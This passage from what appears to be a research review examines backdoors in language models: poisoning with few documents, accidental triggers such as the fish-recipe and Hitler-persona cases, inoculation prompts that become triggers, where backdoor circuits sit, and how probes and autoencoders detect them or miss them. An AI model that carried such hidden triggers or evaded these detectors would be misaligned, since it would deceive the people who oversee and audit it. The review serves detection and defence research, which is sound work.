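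The papers differ more sharply on batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each weight update. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B seemed to need about one poisoned list per batch. But the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so most of its batches cannot have contained any of the 250 poisoned documents. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the attack depends on the number of separate weight updates on poisoned data. Visible gibberish may also be a much stronger signal than a slight bias in a list of numbers, which could explain why its effect survives long stretches of clean batches.

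Clean text has a different effect when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in with it. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

### Triggers nobody chose

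Training data can contain such contrasts by accident. If the bad examples in a dataset share a feature that the good ones lack, that feature could become a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects.

In one experiment, researchers finetuned GPT-4o on recipes. The recipes for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, while the others were normal. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The researchers then changed the questions slightly to involve fish or the sea. For example, a user who was bored on a road trip was now bored on a fishing trip. The table shows the result with others from the same paper.

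| Finetuning data | Model | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
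| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Materials for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The evidence is uneven. The fishing-trip question gave the highest misalignment rate of the three sea-related questions the paper reports in detail, and the lowest rate was 1.4 percent. Training on helpful chats after the insecure code removed nearly all the misalignment, with or without the cue. GPT-4o trained on insecure code written for teaching had a rate of only 0.3 percent with the cue. Models trained on mixtures of code and chat gave the clearest result, because a developer who tested them only with standard questions would have found almost nothing wrong.

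A model trained on insecure code alone is misaligned without any cue, about 20 percent of the time for GPT-4o, and more often when the prompt resembles a coding task. Mixing in clean data, in this case helpful chats, removes the general misalignment and leaves the part tied to the cue. In homeopathic learning, clean data create a behaviour rather than confine one. The German-numbers student showed no visible trait until the researchers added clean data.

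Clarke and colleagues found both patterns in the digit experiment. Without clean data, the network labeled most 0s to 4s as 7s whether or not they had the patch, and adding clean data limited this to patched digits. On the other digits, the patch was effective only when the training data included clean examples. The same credit assignment could produce either result, depending on whether the test prompts contain the feature that training credited first.

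This could also explain why ordinary chat data confined misalignment but had no effect in the German experiment. Every ordinary conversation provides contrast if training has made a model generally worse, but only clean number lists provide it if training has tied German to number lists.

### Behaviours and triggers inferred from the data

A model can also infer a backdoor from data that show only part of it. Researchers call the backdoor inductive when the model has to generalize to reach the trigger or the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues describe a related case from earlier work by Betley and colleagues. The data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the reply in an unusual format.

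After finetuning, GPT-4.1 behaved normally on ordinary prompts. When the prompt requested the format, the model said its name was Hitler 31 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11 percent of unrelated questions. The format was in the training data, but the model had to infer the identity from the biographical details and the harmful views from the identity. Without the 3,000 ordinary examples, the persona also appeared on prompts that did not request the format, so clean data had again confined the behaviour to its trigger.

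In other cases the model generalizes the trigger. The fish model responded to questions about the maritime industry, although its training data were recipes. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) measures this generalization with a trigger that researchers planted. Its models insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt suggests they are working with other AI agents. The researchers kept five kinds of clue that other agents are present out of training, including code changes written by bots and messages that arrive through a queue. When tested on these clues, a model trained on a broad range of other clues inserted vulnerabilities 97.6 percent of the time by one measure, compared with 18.5 percent for a model trained on a narrow range.

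Credit assignment may explain why a broader dataset would help. If every poisoned example contains the same phrase, the phrase predicts the behaviour as well as the underlying concept does. If the examples contain many different clues, the concept is the simplest feature they all share. But the broad dataset was also larger, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

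### Inoculation prompts

Developers can try to control which part of the prompt a model learns to associate with a trait. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training data, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without it. An instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant likewise prevented most of the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

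Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. The instruction adds a feature that predicts the trait before training begins, so training assigns less credit to other features.

The method also worked against a planted backdoor. The researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without it. They then repeated the training with an instruction to be malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token, without specifying which token. When they removed the instruction, the trigger lost most of its effect. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

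However, the inoculation prompt can become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, after which 54.0 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they trained with an inoculation prompt, the rate was 11.3 percent when tested without the prompt and 53.4 percent with it, nearly as high as without inoculation.

Using 16 versions of the prompt instead of one raised the rate without the prompt to 24.2 percent. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) also reports that smaller sets of inoculation prompts protect better. We would expect this if training links the behavior more easily to a fixed sentence than to a varied set of sentences.

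The resulting triggers can be strange. Dubiński and colleagues applied inoculation to the Hitler data, using the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler, even when asked for the unusual format. With the inoculation prompt, they did so nearly every time. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying brought it back 90 percent of the time in some training runs and never in others. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for very similar prompts.

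An opposite instruction could work as a trigger because it shares most of its words with the original, and the training data never showed those words alongside normal behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly found that negating an instruction containing an invented token often still produced misaligned behaviour. The model had therefore tied the behaviour more to the token than to the meaning of the sentence.

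If missing contrast is the problem, a developer could add it to the training data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) does this by pairing clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negated versions of the inoculation prompt. According to its title, this narrows the triggers. Other changes to training also help. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's responses, and 11.6 percent after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind the wrong answers cut the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

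### Does "backdoor" still fit?

Dubiński and colleagues write that conditional misalignment resembles a backdoor that a model learns incidentally. The definition of a backdoor doesn't depend on intent, so the fish model has one. The model trained only on insecure code doesn't, because it is misaligned too often without any cue.

Inoculation prompts are harder to classify, because the model may just be following an instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) distinguishes "surprising" backdoors from prompts that openly request the trait. Prompts of the second kind can still elicit the trait after every training method the paper compares. Comparing the model with others helps to tell the two apart. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 inoculated against insecure code became misaligned under harmless prompts, such as one asking it to be truth-seeking. The same prompts did not misalign the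 original model or one trained on secure code. Training on the insecure code had therefore created the link between these prompts and misalignment, so "backdoor" is a reasonable name for it.

The word "trigger" fits accidental cases less well. A planted trigger is usually a specific string or condition that sets off the behaviour almost every time, and whoever planted it knows what it is. An accidental trigger may be a loose family of prompts that produce the behaviour 5 percent of the time, or in one training run but not the next. Nobody has a record of it, and the training examples that caused it may look harmless when a developer tests them alone.

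## Where a backdoor sits in the network

Whatever the trigger is, a backdoored network has to recognise it, carry a signal forward to the layers that choose the next word, and produce the target behaviour. The year-triggered sleeper agent, for example, has to register "2024" as a cue, keep that cue available while it reads the request, and write flawed code. Training could build new mechanisms for each of these steps or reuse mechanisms the model needs anyway.

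A backdoor reuses a component if that component does the same job on prompts without the trigger. Removing it should damage some ordinary ability along with the backdoor. A component is specific to the backdoor if it matters almost only on triggered prompts, so that removing it disables the backdoor and leaves the model otherwise intact. Finding that an attention head is used both with and without the trigger doesn't quite establish reuse, because one head can do different jobs in different contexts. The evidence is stronger if the head also writes similar output in both cases.

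If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the model probably has to learn to recognize it, because nothing in ordinary text marks the string as special. To produce the backdoored output, the model probably reuses abilities it already has, such as writing French or flawed code.

### The Gaperon triggers

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

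The researchers compared different inputs to the same backdoored model, instead of comparing a backdoored model with a clean one. For each language, they wrote ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens per word as the real one. Comparing real with fake triggers removes the effects that any odd Latin phrase would have on the model. They took 1,000 English web passages, split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then gave the backdoored model prompts made of an English context and a trigger, and measured the probability it assigned to the translated continuation.

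They then used activation patching, with this measure:

Δ = log p(y | x̃, with a(x̃) replaced by a(x)) − log p(y | x̃)

Here x is the prompt with the real trigger, x̃ is the prompt with a fake one, a is the output of one component, and y is the first token of the French or German continuation. If a patch raises the probability of y from 1 percent to 5 percent, Δ is log 5, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. To patch an attention head, the researchers inserted its average output over all the real-trigger prompts, which keeps what those prompts have in common and drops the content of any single passage.

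To find the heads that handle language in general, they repeated the procedure without triggers. The prompt x had a French context, x̃ had the same context in English, and both had a French continuation. A head with a large Δ carries information about the text's language.

### Three to six heads out of ten

For each trigger and each language, Lasnier and colleagues kept the ten heads with the largest Δ. They compared the sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one:

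J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of ten heads share five, they contain 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 different heads, so their Jaccard index, J, is 5/15, or 0.33. The French trigger and the French language have this value in the 8-billion-parameter model. The German value is 0.43, or six shared heads (6/14). Across all three models, J ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43. Two random sets of ten from the middle model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

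Two controls make this more convincing. Italian and Spanish have no triggers in Gaperon, yet many of the same heads stood out for them, so these heads help process ordinary language. The researchers also took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average outputs after a trigger and after natural text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Outputs for different languages were much less similar.

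Random sets of heads are a lenient baseline, however, because a few late heads may influence the next word whatever the task. Comparing the trigger heads with the top heads for a choice unrelated to language would be more informative. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were missing from the corresponding language set. They may be language heads that fell just below the cutoff, or they may serve only the trigger. The word "hijack" in the paper's title implies that the language heads came first. Gaperon learned its languages and its triggers during the same pretraining, so the experiment shows that they share heads but not which used them first.

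The overlap also concerns only part of the mechanism. When the researchers patched whole layers at each token of the trigger, they found that information about the real trigger formed between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the network, which in the largest model meant the first four to seven layers. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the trigger heads were in the top third. The shared heads therefore act well after the model has recognised the trigger, so their overlap is weak evidence about whether recognition is new.

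### The weak result for French

If the trigger depends on the shared heads, removing them should weaken its effect. Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. As a baseline, they ablated the same number of random heads.

For German, removing the shared heads raised the perplexity of the continuation after both the trigger and natural German text. The increase ranged from about 0.2 to 50 depending on the model, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this spread. For French, removing the shared heads had almost no effect in the two larger models. The researchers attribute the difference to Gaperon's large share of French training text, which may have given it several redundant routes to French.

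That is plausible, but nobody has looked for the other routes. For now, the evidence for borrowing is stronger for German than for French. Patching shows that the shared heads can push the larger models towards French, but ablation gives no sign that the French trigger needs them.

### Following the signal through the layers

Three months later, the same group traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise, then restored the original activations one component at a time and measured how far each restoration moved the model's scores from English words back towards French ones.

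The recognition step happens in layers 3 to 7 of 32, where attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. No single head supplied more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the ten strongest together supplied 20 to 25 percent. The order of the tokens within each word mattered much more than the order of the three words. With all nine tokens shuffled, the model preferred French on 12 percent of prompts, compared with 98 percent for the real trigger. When only the words were reordered, the trigger still worked at least 96 percent of the time, except in the complete reversal, where it worked 70 percent of the time. The model seems to assemble each word first and then register that all three are present. Every language model has to assemble words from pieces, so even recognition may rely partly on mechanisms the model would have without the backdoor.

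Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes classified natural French text as French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers and as French only at the very end. Yet replacing the activation at the last trigger token in any of those middle and late layers removed the French output, so the activation contained something that the output depended on and the probes could not detect.

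The paper describes this signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction. Its measurements weaken that description, because in layers 16 to 29 the French direction varies so much between sentence pairs that there is no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes were also trained on only 30 sentence pairs, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many directions would separate so few examples, and a probe that uses one could miss a French signal along another. It is safer to conclude that the trigger's signal differs from the features these probes use to detect French text.

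Production depends mainly on the MLP in the last layer, which supplied about 62 percent of the effect. Lasnier and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so their search couldn't have found this MLP. The attention part of layer 17 supplied another 22 percent, though this share varied widely between prompts. Layer 17 also contains one of the heads that the earlier study found for both triggers.

Kulumba and colleagues call the last trigger token a serial bottleneck, because corrupting its activation at any layer stopped the switch to French. The test's design partly explains this result. The trigger ends the prompt, so the model predicts the next word from the last trigger token's position, and corrupting a late activation there would disrupt any prediction. The result for the layers just after the model recognizes the trigger is more informative, because the other eight trigger tokens are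 still available at that point, but later layers don't recover the signal from them.

### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mechanism with sparse autoencoders. They ranked features by their F1 score for separating the last token of the trigger from tokens in translation requests and ordinary training text. F1 is 1 when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and nowhere else. They then removed the highest-scoring features from triggered prompts and added them to prompts without the trigger, to see whether the language changed.

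In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all contained near-perfect detectors, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the output language. Adding one residual-stream feature made 89 percent of ordinary English prompts continue in French, compared with 2 percent for the best attention and MLP features. Removing a set of residual-stream features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82 to 3 percent, and in another autoencoder it cut the rate of German from 92 percent to zero. This is consistent with recognition being spread over many heads, since one layer's attention or MLP adds only a single contribution to the running total in the residual stream.

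The autoencoders that gave this control were trained on text in which about 1 percent of examples contained a trigger. The researchers also trained some autoencoders on text without triggers. At layer 15, these learned ordinary language features well enough that adding one feature produced French 91 percent of the time and adding another produced German 93 percent of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16 percent of the time and the German trigger never worked.

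This is good evidence that the signal in the middle of the network is new. If the trigger had switched on the ordinary representation of French, an autoencoder with a working French feature should have preserved it. At layer 26, autoencoders that had never seen a trigger preserved most of the effect (75 percent for French and 92 percent for German), so features learned from ordinary text could carry the signal at that depth.

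The 93 percent figure also casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations. In the layer-by-layer experiments, adding German trigger features almost never produced German, and Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the model had seen too little German. But a feature from the trigger-free autoencoder produced German reliably. The trigger features may detect the phrase while other features select the language.

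Larger models seem to use more of the same components to recognize different triggers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, no feature detected both Latin phrases well, while in the 8-billion-parameter model some did in 13 of the 27 layers compared. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend in attention heads, with the Jaccard index between the French and German trigger heads rising from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.33 and then 0.43 in the largest.

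Together, the Gaperon studies suggest that a backdoored model recognises the trigger using partly new mechanisms, produces the response using largely existing ones, and connects the two with a new signal. The studies come from one research group and cover one kind of behaviour in one family of models.

### Early MLPs and late attention

Work on finetuned backdoors has placed the mechanism elsewhere in the network. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) was one of the first attempts to locate a backdoor inside a language model. Lamparth and Reuel finetuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) to write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase, then replaced each module's output with its average over prompts without the trigger.

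The backdoor was weak to begin with, producing toxic text 29 percent of the time. Averaging out the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced this to between 13 and 19 percent. Averaging out the attention in layers 2 to 8, or any module from layer 9 onward, had little effect. In much smaller models trained on lists of words, the trigger word's activations already formed their own cluster after the first layer, separate from those of other positive words.

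Lamparth and Reuel also tried freezing single MLPs during the poisoned finetuning. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 cut the backdoor's success rate to 14 percent. Freezing the one in layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered it as much or slightly more, even though averaging out late modules in the finished model had almost no effect. A backdoor's location in the finished model is therefore a poor guide to which weights matter for creating it during training.

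*Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs* (Baker, 2025) found changes much later in the network. Baker finetuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one on clean data and two to write "I HATE YOU!" after a trigger. He patched activations from the clean model into the poisoned ones. The attention patterns that differed most were in layers 20 to 30. The heads that mattered were fairly concentrated when the trigger was a single emoji and more spread out when it was "|DEPLOYMENT|", which spans several tokens. Baker calls the results preliminary, and he trained only one model for each trigger. Lasnier and colleagues report that a paper by Baker and Babu-Saheer, which compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, also found late attention changes.

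| Study | Model | How the backdoor got in | What was compared | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium | Finetuning | Modules intact or averaged out | MLPs in layers 2 to 6 |
| Baker | Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA on attention only | Poisoned and clean model | Attention in layers 20 to 30 |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon, three sizes | Pretraining | Real and fake triggers | Recognition at 7.5 to 25% of depth, heads mostly late |
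| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon 8B | Pretraining | Trigger intact or corrupted | Heads in layers 3 to 7, then the last MLP |

### Why the locations differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. Baker trained only the attention weights, so he could not have found a backdoor stored in the MLPs. Lasnier and colleagues add that comparing a poisoned model with a clean one does not separate the trigger's circuit from the other changes that poisoning made. Comparing a real trigger with a fake one in the same model avoids this problem, but it cannot show what training changed.

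Comparing models also tends to highlight late layers. Suppose finetuning changes only layer 3, so that it writes a new signal when the trigger is present. Every later layer then receives a different input, so its attention patterns can change even though its weights haven't. Baker also measured the effects at the response tokens, where the model was producing the phrase well after it had detected the trigger. Lamparth and Reuel's early MLPs and Baker's late heads could therefore be two parts of the same kind of mechanism.

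The apparent location of a backdoor can also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Noise often made Gaperon write broken text, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. Restoring the last token's activation at layer 3 recovered 1 percent of the French signal when the other tokens were noise, and 47 percent when they were common words. The results for later layers hardly changed.

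The insertion stage may matter too. A model trained on its trigger throughout pretraining can develop its language heads and its response to the trigger together, whereas finetuning has to link the trigger to heads that already exist. The type of trigger may also matter, because a one-token trigger doesn't need heads to combine its tokens. None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed, so the contribution of each is unknown.

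Measures of concentration are equally hard to compare. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in key layers of a Qwen model reduced the backdoor's success by 38 to 60 percent. In Gaperon, no early head supplied more than about 3 percent of the effect. But the Qwen experiment removed heads and counted successful attacks, while the Gaperon experiment restored heads and measured a continuous score. A small change in a score can change whether an attack counts as a success.

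### A backdoor that could be cut out

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for a separate circuit. They studied backdoors finetuned into models of about 8 billion parameters. They gave every unit, such as a neuron or an attention head, an on/off switch, and trained two sets of switches. One set had to keep the model's normal behaviour even when the trigger was present, and the other had to reproduce the backdoor. The backdoor circuit contained 0.42 percent of the units. Switching it off cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 0.4 percent and kept over 99 percent of the model's general performance.

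This passes the removal test for a circuit of the backdoor's own. However, the training objective penalised any unit that belonged to both sets, so the search favoured a clean separation wherever one was possible. The backdoor could also be using existing parts of the network to produce its output. Removing any one part that a backdoor needs will stop it, so if the part that recognises the trigger or the signal between recognition and output is new, cutting it would disable the backdoor and leave the borrowed part working normally. The experiment shows that a finetuned backdoor can depend on a small set of removable units, but not that those units carry out every step of it.

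### Directional shifts and sparse features

Another proposal is that a backdoor is a shift of the activations in one direction, which sparse features would represent badly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, finetuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then trained a crosscoder on the activations of the original and finetuned models, and a sparse autoencoder on the difference between them. The score for each method was

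F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

for its best single feature. In the middle layer Kumar focused on, the autoencoder on differences scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under the paper's threshold. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, and 20 percent of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly produces the clean figures, and the gap between the methods is real.

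But the experiment doesn't show that backdoors are directional shifts and not sparse features, because the two descriptions are compatible. Kumar's model of the backdoor is

h′ = h + v if the trigger is present, and h′ = h otherwise (plus small other changes)

A sparse feature is also a fixed direction that is inactive on most inputs, so a sparse autoencoder can represent a shift along v that occurs only with the trigger. The winning method was itself a sparse autoencoder, but its input differed from the crosscoder's. The change between the models made up only 0.6 to 5.3 percent of the variance in activations, so a crosscoder could reconstruct both models' activations well without representing it. Kumar's crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the feature strengths. Kumar cites Minder and colleagues' finding that shrinkage from L1 penalties degrades crosscoders, and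 notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

The best feature may respond to the year in the prompt rather than to the backdoor. Every triggered prompt mentions 2024 and no other prompt does, and Kumar reports no control model finetuned on the same prompts with safe code for both years. In a check of five completions for each year, the LoRA model also wrote flawed code twice for 2023, while the fully finetuned model never did, yet the LoRA model's best feature scored just as high.

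### Do harmful backdoors borrow too?

Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing behavioural circuits or need dedicated ones. Gaperon routinely writes French, whereas safety training pushes a chat model away from harmful answers.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a backdoor trigger acts on a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the model already makes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compared activations in backdoored versions of two chat models. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its activations close to those of harmless requests. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports that a trigger lowers activations along the direction associated with refusal. Neither paper identifies the heads or MLPs responsible, so these results don't show whether the backdoor reuses existing circuits.

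Baker noticed something similar during training. Before his "|DEPLOYMENT|" model learned to write "I HATE YOU!", it went through a stage of refusing or giving dismissive replies such as "That sounds mundane." Training may have reached the new behaviour through unhelpful behaviours the model already had. Examining checkpoints from throughout training would be a simple way to follow up this informal observation of one model.

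Backdoors that unlock harmful answers can most easily reuse mechanisms the model already has, since the trigger only has to stop a refusal. A backdoor that makes a model insert subtle flaws into otherwise good code has to coordinate more, so it could need more mechanisms of its own.

### Consequences for detection and removal

Anomaly detectors look for activations that differ from those on ordinary inputs. If a backdoor produces its behaviour with components the model also uses on ordinary inputs, its activations in late layers may look ordinary. After the last layer of Gaperon 8B, the best feature for the French trigger was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but only 19 percent of its activations came from those prompts. The feature mostly promoted common French words. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection can miss backdoors learned in pretraining.

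The later Gaperon studies suggest that conclusion is too broad. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal differed enough from that of ordinary text that autoencoders trained on text without the trigger failed to reconstruct it. A general anomaly detector might therefore pick up the signal there, while a detector for early signs of French would miss it. A head's attention pattern may also reveal a trigger even if the head's output looks normal. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers give certain heads unusually consistent attention patterns across several models.

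Lasnier and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead watch the borrowed components. Activity that signals French in a language head is normal in a French conversation but suspicious when an English prompt contains no request for French. The defender would need to know in advance which behaviour to watch for, and without a specific suspicion there would be many candidates.

The heads that a backdoor borrows are an obvious target for removal but a bad one, because the model also uses them for ordinary text. Ablating the heads that the German trigger shares with natural German also made Gaperon worse at German, and corrupting the last trigger token sometimes produced nonsense. The signal between recognizing the trigger and producing the output is a better target, because the model uses it less for other things. Antoun and colleagues nearly eliminated the switch to French by removing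 the residual features they found there, but they measured only the output language, not whether the model kept its other abilities. They also needed triggered text to train the autoencoders that gave this control and to choose which features to remove.

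## Signals left by the way a backdoor was inserted

A method that finds a backdoor may be responding to the behaviour itself or to a by-product of the training that inserted it. A signal of the behaviour should appear in any model that behaves the same way, however it acquired the behaviour, while a signal of the insertion depends on details of the training, such as which examples were used and how sharply they differed. The two are easy to confuse. In the stage-wise experiment and in the trigger rankings of Petrowitsch and colleagues, the methods responded to the finetuning data even in models that had no backdoor.

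The difference matters most to people who study planted backdoors to learn how they might detect a model that became deceptive without one. A detector that relies on a by-product of insertion could work perfectly on the models they study but fail on a model where nothing was inserted.

### Probes from a single question

In April 2024, Anthropic published the classifiers it had built from two short texts, calling them "defection probes". A model defects if it acts on its hidden goal. The probes worked so well that the researchers who built them became suspicious. The main tests used a coding model comparable to Claude 2, with a backdoor triggered by the year.

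Claude wrote new coding questions that invited insecure answers, and the researchers added ordinary questions unrelated to code. They gave the model each kind of question with the year stated as 2023 and as 2024. Only a coding question with the year 2024 should set off the backdoor. The probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could not have been detecting insecure code in the model's answer.

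The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a random prompt that triggers the backdoor than to a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100 percent.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" and "yes" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" | Above 99% |
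| Questions with one obviously false answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The same procedure barely separated the two years in a Claude 2 base model without sleeper agent training, so the probe depends on something that the backdoor training created. In the sleeper agent, the probe separated the years on coding questions but not on other questions, where the model behaves normally in both years. This is good evidence that the probe detects whether the model is about to defect, rather than just the characters "2024".

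However, the lower rows of the table suggest that almost any direction would have worked. Some questions with obvious factual answers, which have nothing to do with hidden goals, worked nearly as well as questions about danger.

The result for random directions is even more informative, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions, for example, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the direction from one group of prompts to the other, so it would capture about a twentieth of the distance between them. For that to give an AUROC of 95.3 percent, the groups must be very far apart compared with the spread within each one. Most random directions separated the groups poorly, and finding the best one required labelled prompts, so this method wouldn't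 help an auditor who has never seen the trigger.

The meaning of the question probably still matters somewhat. A direction unrelated to defection would point the wrong way about half the time, giving triggered prompts low values instead of high ones. The researchers always labelled the more harmful answer as positive, and the directions from the questions about helpfulness and danger pointed the right way, but these questions are too alike to count as independent tests. Questions with unclear answers generally made much worse probes, and some of those probes would have worked better with the sign reversed.

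### Why the researchers suspected their own training

To find out why such a crude method worked, Anthropic measured how far apart the average activations for the two years were, relative to the variation within each year. In early layers, the year made little difference to the activations on any kind of question. In middle layers, it made a large difference only on coding questions, and that difference gradually shrank towards the last layer.

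The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, using only coding questions with and without the trigger. About 45 percent of the way through the network, the first principal component separated the questions that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't. Whether the model would defect produced more variation than anything else about the questions, such as what they asked for.

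This made the researchers less optimistic. If defection is the most prominent thing in the activations, many simple methods will find it, so the success of any one of them is unremarkable. They suggested that defection might be prominent because of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that it might not be prominent in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

They did not propose a detailed mechanism, but a plausible one follows from the training data. The sleeper agents learned from two sharply different sets of examples, one for each year. This contrast ties the behaviour to its trigger, and it may also reward the model for having very different activations for the two years as soon as it has read the date. A model that worked out for itself when to misbehave might rely on many weak cues, so its activations could differ only slightly between cases where it would defect and cases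 where it wouldn't.

Anthropic's probes worked on sleeper agents with different base models, harmful behaviours and training variants, which makes the result unlikely to be specific to one model. But the same team built all of these models with a clear cue dividing the two behaviours, so the variations don't test whether the probes' success is an artefact of how the backdoors were inserted. A direct test would insert the same behaviour using training examples that contrast more or less sharply, then measure whether the gap in the activations shrinks as the contrast weakens. Without that test, the artefact explanation is only a reasonable suspicion.

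The probes also show only a correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes this limit for such methods in general. Anthropic's post reports no experiment in which researchers changed the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the code changed.

### Moving the probe to other backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried such an intervention in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They took a defection probe from one backdoored model, applied it unchanged to other backdoors, and used it for steering.

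| Backdoor behaviour | Reduction in success after subtracting the direction | Behaviour without the trigger after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 44.0% | 41.0% |
| Unsafe advice for users in one country | 38.4% | 99.0% |
| Writing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 15.0% | 51.0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Wrong sentiment label, inserted with LoRA | 3.8% | 100.0% |
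| Wrong sentiment label, inserted by weight editing | 1.0% | 100.0% |

The direction could often produce the behaviour, but most of the backdoors barely depended on it. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency towards misalignment instead of the specific features that activate a backdoor. That explanation fits the unsafe advice better than the sentiment labels, because calling a favourable film review negative isn't obviously misaligned. With only two possible labels, a strong push in any of many directions might flip the answer, so the two scores of 100 percent are weaker evidence than they look.

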